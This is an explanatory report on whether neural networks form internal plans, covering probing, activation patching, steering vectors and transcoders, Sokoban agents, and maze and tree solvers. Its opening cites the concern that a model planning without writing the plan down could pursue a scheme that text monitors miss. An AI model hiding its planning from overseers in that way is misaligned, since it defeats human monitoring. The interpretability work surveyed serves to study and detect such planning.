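# Planning inside neural networks: how learned plans are formed, and whether they can be read and edited

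## What counts as a plan inside a network, and how to test for one

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing a present action by working out what later actions would lead to. In a classical chess program, programmers wrote the code that generates moves, scores the resulting positions and picks a line, so anyone can print out the lines it considered. A neural network produces a move or a word through a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, were set by training, so any plan it forms cannot be printed out in the same way. Since about 2018, researchers have studied whether some of these networks learn to prepare several steps ahead, where in the arithmetic the preparation happens, and whether editing it changes what the network does next. They have studied game-playing agents and language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one)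 at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a practical reason for this research: a model that planned without writing the plan down could pursue a scheme that nobody monitoring its text would notice.

### The numbers a network computes

A plan for a particular game or sentence would have to be in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, because these differ for every input while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Networks compute activations in layers, each using the results of the one before.

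A recurrent network also carries some activations, called its hidden state, from one time step to the next, and a plan could develop there over several steps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent is built from ConvLSTM layers, which are recurrent layers that work on a grid. Its hidden state has the same eight-by-eight layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, so a researcher can look for information about a square in the numbers at the matching position.

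Language models are mostly transformers, which work differently. Each token position has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work as a sum:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads copy information between positions, so a later token can use what the network computed at an earlier one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's starting representation plus all the contributions up to that point, and researchers can examine what each component added. A plan could be a representation of a later word that is already in the stream at an earlier token, where attention heads can read it.

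### Agents with and without a built-in model

MuZero, a game-playing agent from 2020, is the standard example of explicit planning. It learns a model of its environment and, before acting, runs Monte Carlo tree search on that model. The search extends a tree of possible action sequences, predicts what each would lead to, and selects the action with the best long-run consequences. Because MuZero's designers built this planning in, we know it plans without inspecting its activations.

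A model-free agent has no such part. It maps observations to actions, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. But "model-free" describes only how the agent was designed. A network with enough layers and a hidden state might still learn during training to predict consequences in its activations. Earlier definitions of planning assumed an explicit model of the environment, so they excluded model-free agents.

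### Competing definitions

Bush and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement of an explicit model. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions. In their account, an agent is planning if it forms plans, predicts their consequences by any method, uses those predictions to evaluate the plans, and acts under their influence.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, study the same kind of agent and distinguish representing a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model, such as logistic regression, can extract the plan from the network's state with sufficient accuracy, and if changing the state so that the simple model extracts a different plan makes the network act on that different plan. Search also requires the network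 to generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. By these definitions, a network can hold a single plan, improve it by rules of thumb and carry it out without searching.

Bush and colleagues watched their agent abandon an infeasible route for a longer one and took that as a sign of evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw plans change, but they found no sign that their agent held rival plans at the same time or attached a value to each. They concluded that it does not search, though they stress that their confidence is low. Both descriptions could be true of one network.

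Language models produce words rather than moves on a board, so Hanna and Ameisen define planning in terms of a word that the model will produce later. The model must have an internal representation of that word that meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to output the word later than the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to output a context in which the word fits.

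Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". If a model already represents Austin at the token "Texas", and deleting that representation stops it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, that is forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely, because "is" is the obvious next word whatever the capital is. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" over "a" depends on the noun that follows. A model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" is planning backward.

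Neither condition requires the model to have weighed "accountant" against "bookkeeper". A model with only one candidate word in its activations could satisfy both conditions. It would then be planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, but without the evaluation that Bush and colleagues require. In this report, a plan is a sequence of future actions or words that a network represents before producing them. Look-ahead means using information about a later move or state to choose the present one. Search means comparing alternatives. Evidence for a plan or look-ahead does not by itself show that the network searches.

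### Reading a plan with a probe

The usual first step is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some fact. For Sokoban the fact might be the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square: up, down, left, right, or never. Bush and colleagues let the agent play 3,000 episodes, recorded its activations, and labelled each square by what happened there later on. A linear probe learns one weight vector *w* for each possible answer and computes a score for it, called a logit, by multiplying the weights with the activations *g* entry by entry and adding up:

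logit = *w* · *g*

Take a made-up square with only three activations, *g* = (2, −1, 0.5), and three possible answers.

| Answer | Weights *w* | Logit *w* · *g* |
|---|---|---|
| up | (1, 0, 2) | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 |
| left | (0.5, −1, 0) | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| never | (−1, 1, 2) | −2 − 1 + 1 = −2 |

The probe predicts "up". Softmax, the standard way to convert logits into probabilities, gives about 73% for up, 27% for left and under 1% for never. The real probes were hardly bigger. Each had 160 weights (32 activations times five answers), too few to memorise much.

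A probe can score well even if the network has no plan, because the input alone is sometimes enough to predict what will happen. If a box stands in a corridor with a target at the right-hand end, it will probably go right, and a probe could work that out from a mere copy of the board in the network's activations. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation as a baseline. They scored both with F1, which combines how many of the probe's positive predictions are correct with how many of the true cases it finds (1 is perfect). The probes for box direction on the second layer's activations scored 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions, while the baseline scored 0.31 for "right" and zero for the other three. When both kinds of probe could see a three-by-three patch of squares, the baseline rose to about 0.4 and the activation probes scored 0.93 to 0.94. The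 baseline scored 0.96 on "never" because most squares never have a box pushed off them, so overall accuracy would have hidden its failure on the four directions.

If a probe beats the baseline, the network has done some computation that makes the answer linearly readable, but the result doesn't show how much of that computation concerns the future. Barez and colleagues recommend two further comparisons: probes on random representations, and control tasks, in which the labels are random and any success shows only what the probe itself can memorise. They also warn against powerful nonlinear probes, which may compute the answer themselves from their input.

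### Decodable information and used information

Even with the baseline in place, a probe that passes every control doesn't prove that the model is planning, as Hanna and Ameisen's counterexample shows. Suppose a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. While it is writing 4, a probe could always correctly predict that it will write 10 three steps later. But the model need only add two to the last number at each step. The 10 is predictable because the current number determines it, and the model needn't use any representation of 10 to write 6. A model that outputs the same token forever is an even simpler example.

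The gap also appears in real networks. Following an earlier probing study, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. On Llama-3 8B, a probe reading the last token of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change. So a probe's ability to read the animal doesn't show that the model has planned it. The last token could still matter, because the model could also draw on the prompt's earlier tokens, and Hanna and Ameisen note that several features might jointly determine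 the animal.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar split within one Sokoban agent. A probe for the direction in which the agent would leave each square had an F1 of 72.3 out of 100, but edits along the probe's vectors changed the agent's action as intended in only 7.1% of cases. A probe for the direction of the boxes had an F1 of 86.4, and edits with it succeeded in 49.3% of cases. One reading is that the network acts on a plan for the boxes and the agent's own moves follow from that plan. The 7.1% figure also depends on how the edit was made. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square and left contradictory information on the others, whereas Bush and colleagues edited whole routes on purpose-built levels and steered the agent's path with much more success.

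### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens. The methods for doing this differ in how strong the evidence from a positive result is.

Ablation removes a component or sets it to zero. If the behaviour then breaks down, the network depended on the component in that situation, at least as it was running at that moment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can err in both directions. An important component may look dispensable because, after researchers ablate attention heads, components further downstream partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. An unrelated component can look essential because removing it disrupts other components downstream. Something similar happens in zebra finches. Suddenly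 silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song at once because it also upsets circuits downstream, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from a run on a different input. For example, a researcher might copy the activations at "Ohio" into a run on "The capital of Texas is". If the model then writes "Columbus", the copied activations were enough to change the answer. This is a stricter test than ablation in one respect, because the output has to change to something specific rather than just get worse. But the patch may not have carried a plan. The copied activations hold the name of the state, and the model may have looked up the capital only when it was time to write it. Patching finds a place where a difference between two inputs matters, but it doesn't show whether the activations there hold a decision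 already made or only information used to make one later. Hu and colleagues add that the results can vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and measures the output.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to push behaviour towards a chosen outcome. Barez and colleagues describe a common recipe: average the activations over examples of the wanted behaviour, subtract the average over examples of the unwanted one, multiply the difference by a strength α and add it. The weight vector of a probe can serve as well. In the made-up square above, adding the "left" weights once gives (2.5, −2, 0.5). The logit for left rises from 2 to 3.25, but the logit for up rises too, from 3 to 3.5, because the two directions overlap, and the probe still reads "up". Taufeeque and colleagues get round this by calculating the smallest change that lifts the wanted logit to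 a target value:

new *h* = *h* + *p* × max(0, α − *h* · *p*) / ‖*p*‖²

Here *h* is the activations, *p* is the probe's weight vector, and ‖*p*‖² is its squared length. The symbol α now stands for the target value. For multi-way probes, they also set the logits of the other answers to zero.

If steering works, the direction can influence the behaviour, but it is less certain that the network relies on that direction without intervention. A strong push takes the activations outside their range in training, and Bush and colleagues saw their success rates fall when the strength was too high as well as when it was too low. An added vector may also disturb several features at once and produce the desired result through features other than the intended one. Random vectors of similar size are a useful check. In one test, Bush and colleagues edited the first layer to make the agent push a box along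 the longer of two routes. The probe's vectors succeeded 56.2% of the time and random vectors 31.5%, so the effect specific to the probe's vectors was 24.7 percentage points.

Transcoders address an earlier difficulty, namely that single activations often respond to several unrelated concepts and so resist labelling. A transcoder is a separate model that imitates one MLP inside the network. From the MLP's input *h* it computes a much longer list of features *z*, and from the features it rebuilds the MLP's output:

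*z* = f(*W* *h* + *b*)
output ≈ *V* *z* + *c*

Here *f* is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the matrices *W* and *V* and the offsets *b* and *c*, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any given input. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features each. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. They can then trace how much each feature directly raises others, through to the output word, which gives a graph called a feature circuit. They can also set a feature to zero or multiply it, and add the resulting change in the transcoder's output to the MLP's real output. One could then test whether "accountant" leads to "an".

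Of all these methods, transcoders come closest to showing a route from a future word to a present one, but their reconstruction of the activations is imperfect. The graph represents what the reconstruction misses as unlabeled error terms, which may contain part of the mechanism. The tracing method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it misses any influence that a feature has on where the model attends. If the transcoder has no feature for a plan, the plan will seem to be absent. And, as Hu and colleagues point out, sparse features are not a unique decomposition of the activations. Another training run may produce different features, so a feature called "accountant" is partly a product of the tool.

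Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role, a distinction that matters for all four methods. If an edit changes the behaviour, the thing edited is causally relevant. To show that it has the role of a plan, the edit must have the effects a plan would have, at the right times, changing both the later action and the earlier steps that prepare for it. Showing that a network searches would take more evidence. Researchers would want to find two or more candidate plans in the activations at the same time, find a value that tracks how good each plan is, and show that altering this value changes which plan the network chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such a value with a probe and did not find one, which is largely why they doubt that their agent searches, though they allow that it may be searching by some other heuristic.

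## Agents that behave as if they plan (2018–2019)

The Sokoban agents that researchers later probed and edited follow a DeepMind design that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) presented in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They judged whether the agent planned by how it played, without examining its activations. They questioned whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that copies an explicit-model planner almost perfectly, just because of how the network works inside. Instead, they looked for abilities that planning should bring: coping with unfamiliar situations, learning from fairly little data, and doing better with more time to think.

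### Sokoban and its permanent mistakes

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor squares, with some boxes and an equal number of targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player solves the level by getting every box onto a target.

The game is difficult because the player can't pull boxes. To push a box left, the player has to stand on its right. If a box is in the top-left corner, with walls above it and to its left, the player can push it only from the right or from below, and a wall blocks both pushes. The box can never move again, so the level is lost unless the corner is a target. A box against a long straight wall is a less obvious trap. The player can slide it along the wall but can't get behind it to push it away, so the level is lost if there is no target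 along that wall. Even pushing a box onto a target can be a mistake if the box then blocks the way to another target.

A single push can therefore make a Sokoban level unsolvable long before the player runs out of useful moves. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) chose the game for *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* because such mistakes force human players to plan ahead. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. That result concerns levels of unlimited size, not the small ones in these experiments.

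Guez and colleagues used rewards that could encourage short-sighted play. The agent got 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, −1 for each box it pushed off one, and −0.01 for each step. Training also discounted future rewards by 3% per step. Weber and colleagues' agents took roughly fifty steps to solve a level, and at that distance a reward of 10 counts for 10 × 0.97⁵⁰, or about 2.2. An agent that always went for the nearest target would collect some small rewards early but sometimes miss the reward for finishing the level.

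### The Boxoban levels

An agent trained on only a few levels could memorise their solutions, so the experiments needed many levels. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released theirs as *boxoban levels*. Every Boxoban level is a ten-by-ten grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always walls, so the playable area is at most eight by eight.

The easiest set, "unfiltered", comes straight from a level generator, so it includes the occasional difficult level. It has 900,000 levels for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small network that solved about 95% of the easy levels, then kept newly generated levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a stronger network failed to solve in ten attempts. These levels are therefore hard for networks of this family, though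 not necessarily for a person or a search program.

### How the DRC agent works

Guez and colleagues called their design Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A DRC(*D*, *N*) agent has *D* recurrent layers and runs through all of them *N* times before each move.

An encoder first turns an 80-by-80-pixel picture of the board into a ten-by-ten grid with 32 numbers per square. It uses convolutional layers, which compute the numbers at each position from a small patch around it. These layers use the same weights at every position, so they can apply what they learn about a box beside a wall anywhere on the board.

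The encoded board then goes to the ConvLSTM layers. Each one has a memory and an output, both laid out like the encoded board. On every pass the layer updates them like this:

new memory = *keep* × old memory + *write* × candidate
output = *reveal* × tanh(new memory)

The multiplications are entry by entry, and tanh squeezes a number into the range from −1 to 1. *Keep*, *write* and *reveal* are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes separately for each square. Where *keep* is near 1, the layer keeps what it had stored about that square. Where *write* is near 1, it stores the new candidate. The layer computes the gates and the candidate from three-by-three patches of the encoded board, of its own previous output and of the output of the layer below. The first layer has nothing below it, so it takes the last layer's output from the previous pass.

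Guez and colleagues called each pass through the layers a tick. The weights and the board stay the same from tick to tick, and only the state changes. If *F* is one tick, *s* the state and *x* the encoded board, three ticks give

new *s* = *F*(*F*(*F*(old *s*, *x*), *x*), *x*)

In DRC(3,3), the version that most later research uses, each tick runs three layers in order. Each layer needs the previous layer's result, so three ticks per action give 3 × 3 = 9 layers of sequential computation with only three sets of weights. Each layer can carry detailed information roughly one square further across the grid, so nine layers are just enough to cross the playing area. The network also computes the average and maximum of each of its 32 channels over the whole board and sends them to every square at the next tick. This spreads information faster but preserves little detail about where things are.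 The state carries over between moves, so after ten moves it has passed through ninety layers.

At the end, an output head flattens the grid into a single list, combines it with the encoded board and computes two things: a probability for each action, and an estimate *v* of the future reward. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to

(*g* − *v*) × ∇ log π(*a*)

where *a* is the action the agent took, π(*a*) the probability it gave that action, and *g* the discounted reward that followed, partly estimated. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights so that log π(*a*) rises fastest. If things went better than the estimate, the action becomes more likely in similar positions, and if they went worse, less likely. Training never asks the network to predict the next board, and no part of the design generates sequences of moves. If DRC agents plan, they learned to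 do so because it brought in reward.

### Against agents with planning built in

The obvious rival was the imagination-augmented agent, or I2A, of Weber and colleagues. For each possible action, I2A uses a learned model of the game to simulate taking that action and several more after it. One network summarises each simulated sequence, and another combines the summaries with information from the real board to choose a move. In 2017, I2A solved 85% of Sokoban levels when it simulated five steps ahead and over 90% with fifteen, while an ordinary model-free agent solved fewer than 60% and an enlarged one solved 70%. When Weber and colleagues replaced the model with one that just returned the current board, performance fell far below I2A's, which showed that the simulated futures mattered. It was reasonable to conclude that a built-in model was worth having in Sokoban.

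Two years later the ranking looked different. Guez and colleagues trained several kinds of network and tested them on unfiltered levels they had not seen in training:

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | none | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep convolutional network, no memory) | none | 14% | 96% |
| CNN (simpler convolutional network, no memory) | none | 25% | 92% |
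| I2A | imagined sequences of moves | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) (memory without a grid) | none | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | tree of possible actions | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | repeated updates of the value of each position | 12% | 56% |

The 84% slightly understates how well I2A can perform, because Guez and colleagues trained its model of the game together with the agent and used a fixed set of training levels, whereas Weber and colleagues had trained the model beforehand. The gap to 99% is still wide.

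The table is less clear evidence about planning, because both memoryless convolutional networks also beat every network with a planning structure. Either they plan too, within a single pass, or a network can solve more than nine in ten of these levels without planning. DRC(3,3) stands out more for how quickly it learned. Its lead also grows on difficult levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained both designs again, their DRC solved 99.3% of unfiltered levels and 76.6% of medium ones after two billion steps, against 97.9% and 59.4% for their ResNet. This replication is useful because in an earlier attempt by another group, the DRC learned more slowly and peaked lower than in the original.

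Built-in structure did help on tasks it suited. In a simple navigation game on a 32-by-32 grid, VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps, while DRC(3,3) solved only 30%. By ten million steps, VIN solved 97% and DRC(3,3) 99%. On the hard Boxoban levels, explicit search was more accurate but slower. The best DRC agent solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search that used a small DRC network to suggest moves solved 94% in ten hours. But MuZero did worse than DRC agents in a later comparison that Bush and colleagues cite.

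Guez and colleagues also tried other ways of arranging nine layers of computation. One layer repeated nine times did worse than DRC(3,3). Nine different layers run once each learned more slowly than DRC(3,3), but ended up about level with it on the unfiltered set and beat it on the medium set, 94% to 91.5%. So repetition within a move isn't essential to playing well. A long chain of computation seems to help if it has enough separate weights.

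### Fewer levels, more boxes, more time

To see how well the agents learned from limited data, Guez and colleagues trained them on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different levels. They compared DRC(3,3) with DRC(1,1), which has a single layer that runs once per move. With 10,000 training levels, the share of levels solved was 6.5 percentage points lower in testing than in training for DRC(3,3), and 33.5 points lower for DRC(1,1). The bigger network memorised less, or at least relied less on memorising, although it might have been expected to memorise more.

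The limit was on the number of different levels, not the amount of practice. With at most 120 steps per attempt, a billion steps of training would take an agent through each of 10,000 levels more than 800 times. The result is good evidence that DRC(3,3) learned something general about Sokoban, but doesn't show that it did so from little experience.

The next test put up to seven boxes on a grid of the same size, although the agents had trained with only four. At seven boxes, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points and still solved over 90% of levels, while DRC(1,1) lost 18.5. I2A had dropped from 87% to 53% in the same test two years earlier. On this measure, DRC(3,3), which had no built-in model, handled unfamiliar levels much better than I2A, which simulated moves in advance.

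In their last test, Guez and colleagues made trained agents wait at the start of a level by replacing up to ten of their actions with ones that did nothing. The network kept computing during these "thinking steps". The board stayed the same, so the agents received no new information, and they hadn't trained with such pauses. The DRC networks still solved about 5% more of the medium levels, while a simpler LSTM without a grid showed no such gain. Taufeeque and colleagues later measured a similar improvement and found that the agent sometimes paces early in a level, apparently to get extra time to compute.

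This behavioural result is the hardest to explain with a fixed table of good responses, because the networks played better on the same board after more computation. Guez and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned an algorithm for approximate planning and worked out their plans over many steps.

### The objection from heuristics

The same results could come from a network that has learned many good rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues ask whether DRC agents plan internally or only appear to because they have learned complex heuristics. An agent using a heuristic in this sense picks a move from features of the current position, without working out a sequence of later moves. One such heuristic is "Don't push a box into a corner that isn't a target", and another might be "Deal first with the box that is blocking the others".

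Rules like these would carry over to new levels, since corners and corridors look much the same everywhere and a convolutional network applies its rules to the whole board. They could carry over to seven boxes too. They could also explain the gain from thinking steps. Applying a rule well may require information about which squares the player can reach, or which target is closest to a box by a walkable route. This information spreads across the grid layer by layer, and around winding walls it may need more than nine layers to arrive. Extra ticks would then improve the information available to the rules, and the agent would play better without ever representing a sequence of moves. The LSTM's failure to improve doesn't rule this out, because it has no grid for the information to spread across.

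More tests of the same type could make one account more or less plausible, but they couldn't establish which is correct, because a large enough collection of rules can reproduce any record of play. Guez and colleagues' example of a network that copies a planner almost perfectly illustrates this. They were willing to say that such a network plans, which is a defensible use of the word. But as Taufeeque and colleagues point out, Guez and colleagues claimed that the DRC plans internally without defining precisely what that means.

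Two agents could make identical moves but choose them differently. When the first makes its opening move, its activations already contain the route along which it will push a box twenty moves later. The second works out each push only when it gets there. Researchers couldn't distinguish the agents by their moves, but they could by using a probe followed by an intervention, because only the first agent has a stored route to read and replace.

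## Redirecting small maze and tree solvers (2023–2024)

In a network that finds its way through a maze, researchers could edit a stored route, the goal (the place the network is heading for) or the map (its record of which squares connect). Any of these edits can send the network somewhere new, but only an edit to the route changes a plan. A driver who uses a street map to choose each turn at the junction will end up elsewhere if someone changes the destination, even though the driver never had a list of turns.

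### The goal: moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a model-free agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and chooses each move from a picture of the maze. The agent starts at the bottom left, and in training the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

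In about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese forks off from the path to the corner, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances together predicted whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which is odd, because an agent that worked out the best route should go by the number of steps, not the distance through walls. Leaving this distance out lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, and Mini and colleagues are cautious about whether it influences the agent. If it does, the agent's choice of path depends partly on how close the cheese is in a straight line.

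The network has 128 channels at its halfway point, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and, by looking at pictures of the channels, found 11 whose positive activations followed it. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. So these channels affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location. The contrast was weaker when they averaged over every free square of a maze, with the move probabilities shifting by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it was in a random place.

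The most striking edit changed a single activation out of 32,768. Mini and colleagues set one position in channel 55 to +5.5, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked across a whole maze, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated a score for the direct path to it:

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

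Here *t* is the number of steps and *p*₁ to *p*ₜ are the probabilities that the agent gives to the correct moves. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with an edit to all 11 channels. These scores are not success rates, because an agent that gave every correct move a probability of 0.695 would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰), though it might still arrive after a detour. Real cheese on the target square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

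The edits worked worst on squares far from the path between the start and the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. Their steering vectors each worked only when added or only when subtracted. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to.

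Mini and colleagues found and edited the network's representation of a goal. The 11 channels encode a location but no route to it, and the rest of the network, which they left unchanged, still had to find the way. An agent would respond to the edit whether it computes a full route to the cheese or chooses each turn as it reaches it.

### The map: opening a wall

Transformers can also solve mazes written as text. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained models to write out the path through a maze square by square (*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, 2023). Each input listed the connections between neighbouring squares in random order, followed by the start and the target. The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations at the marker token just before the path, to predict whether each side of each square had a wall. In their best model, the probes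 could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from this one token, most accurately at the second layer. The probes' task was somewhat easier because the outer walls are always there.

The model sometimes moved through walls even though it had the map. On one type of six-by-six maze, it reached the target in 99.2% of attempts, but only 84.0% of its paths obeyed the walls, so in at least 15% of attempts it reached the target by crossing a wall. It was also worse at choosing the first step (86.7% correct) than at continuing a correct path from a random point along it (99.2%). That makes sense, since the first step may depend on the whole route while most later steps only follow a corridor, but we can't tell from these scores how the model chooses the first step.

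Ivanitskiy and colleagues had only correlational evidence that the model uses the map. The map became easier to read at the same stages of training when the model got better at mazes, but some models did well without any map that linear probes could read.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran the missing interventions in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. A semicolon follows each connection in the text, and attention heads in the first layer copy the connection's two squares to that semicolon. To isolate single connections, they used a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but reconstructs the activations it receives instead of imitating a layer. Terry had one feature for each connection. Stan combined a feature for the particular connection with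 a general one active at every semicolon.

Spies and colleagues opened a wall by switching on the feature for the missing connection at all the semicolons, and closed a passage by setting its feature to zero. In one example, they added a connection between two neighbouring squares, and Terry wrote a path through the new gap, which would have been correct if the gap had been in the text. They tested each connection on 200 mazes. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them.

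Stan's results were poorer, but not all of the failures are evidence against the edits. Adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, even though Spies and colleagues switched on only the specific feature, not the general one. Removing a connection never worked, because the mazes for that test had more connections than Stan could handle even before the edit. Stan could sometimes handle an extra connection added as a feature, although it would have failed with the same connection in the text.

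Earlier attempts to edit such maps along the direction of a linear probe had failed. Spies and colleagues think that in models like Stan, editing along this direction also disturbed the general semicolon feature. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) offers a more general explanation. Several layers may build and use a map at the same time, so controlling the map can require edits at several layers even when it can be read from one.

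The map edits are easier to interpret than the cheese edits, because we can predict how the path will change from the altered maze. But they don't reveal a plan either, because the models could have worked out the new path in advance or one square at a time as they wrote it.

### Travelling without a stored route

A more recent experiment used a much larger map, the streets of Manhattan. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues had trained a transformer on random taxi rides there. It made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs was so tangled that they concluded the model had not learned the real one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's activations and reached a different conclusion. Using directions computed from average activations, they could decode 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.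 They then changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move reached the destination in at least one test case.

They also found what they call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the current intersection to the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it over 12 moves with a median error of about 18 degrees. When they removed it, the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations but still made legal turns, so editing the goal can leave the taxi's use of the map intact.

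At each step, the representation of the current intersection makes legal moves more likely, and the compass makes moves towards the destination more likely. Neither contains a list of later turns, yet the model reached its destination on 81% of trips between points typically 32 moves apart. Its training rides had started only nine moves from the destination. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of its illegal turns to a weak signal for the taxi's position, which let the representations of other intersections interfere. Illegal turns are therefore poor evidence that a network's internal map is wrong, and finding an accurate map doesn't explain how the network reaches its destination.

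### The route: climbing from the goal to the root

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to write the path from the root of a tree to a goal at the end of one of its branches. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, and the input lists its edges from parent to child, plus the goal and the root. The model has six layers with one attention head each, and it got the entire path right on 99.7% of 15,000 trees it hadn't seen in training.

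Going down the tree is difficult because a node can have two children, and nothing about the children themselves reveals which one leads to the goal. Going up is easy because every node has only one parent. The network therefore starts at the goal and climbs, which is known as backward chaining. The following tree is from one of Brinkmann and colleagues' examples, with the edges rearranged here to show the two branches:

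14→11, 11→1, 1→3, 3→0, 0→4, 4→2, 2→7, 7→15, 15→13
14→10, 10→5, 5→12, 12→9, 9→8, 8→6

The root is 14 and the goal is 13. In the first layer, the attention head copies each parent's number to the position of its child, so the child's position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last token, where the model will predict the next node. In each later layer, the head finds the edge whose child is the node most recently copied to the last token, and copies that edge's parent there. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads.

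| Layer | Node added at the last token | Edge used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | none (copied from the prompt) |
| 2 | 15 | 15→13 |
| 3 | 7 | 7→15 |
| 4 | 2 | 2→7 |
| 5 | 4 | 4→2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0→4 |

Suppose the model has written 14, 11, 1, 3, 0 and has to choose the next node. The climb has reached 0, and the node just below it on the chain is 4, the correct next step. The last token now holds all the remaining nodes, 4, 2, 7, 15 and 13, though the network found them in reverse order.

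The same climb isn't enough at the start of the path. The first layer does the setup and each later layer can climb one edge, so a network with *L* layers can climb *L* − 1 edges this way. The root is nine edges above the goal, but the climb covers only five. The chain stops at node 0, four edges short of the root, so the network still can't determine whether the next node should be 11 or 10.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that in such cases the network does some of the climbing at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, which it uses as working memory. They call these register tokens. At each one, the network selects a node before the goal appears in the text and climbs from there. In this tree, one register token might hold the stretch from 2 up to 3, and another the stretch from 3 up to 14. The last layers can join these to the chain from the goal wherever the pieces overlap, and the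 joined route shows that 11 is the correct first step.

As a fallback, the last two layers also identify the current node's children and make those that have children of their own more likely, since a dead end is seldom the right choice when the goal is far away. This wouldn't help at the root of this tree, because 11 and 10 both have children.

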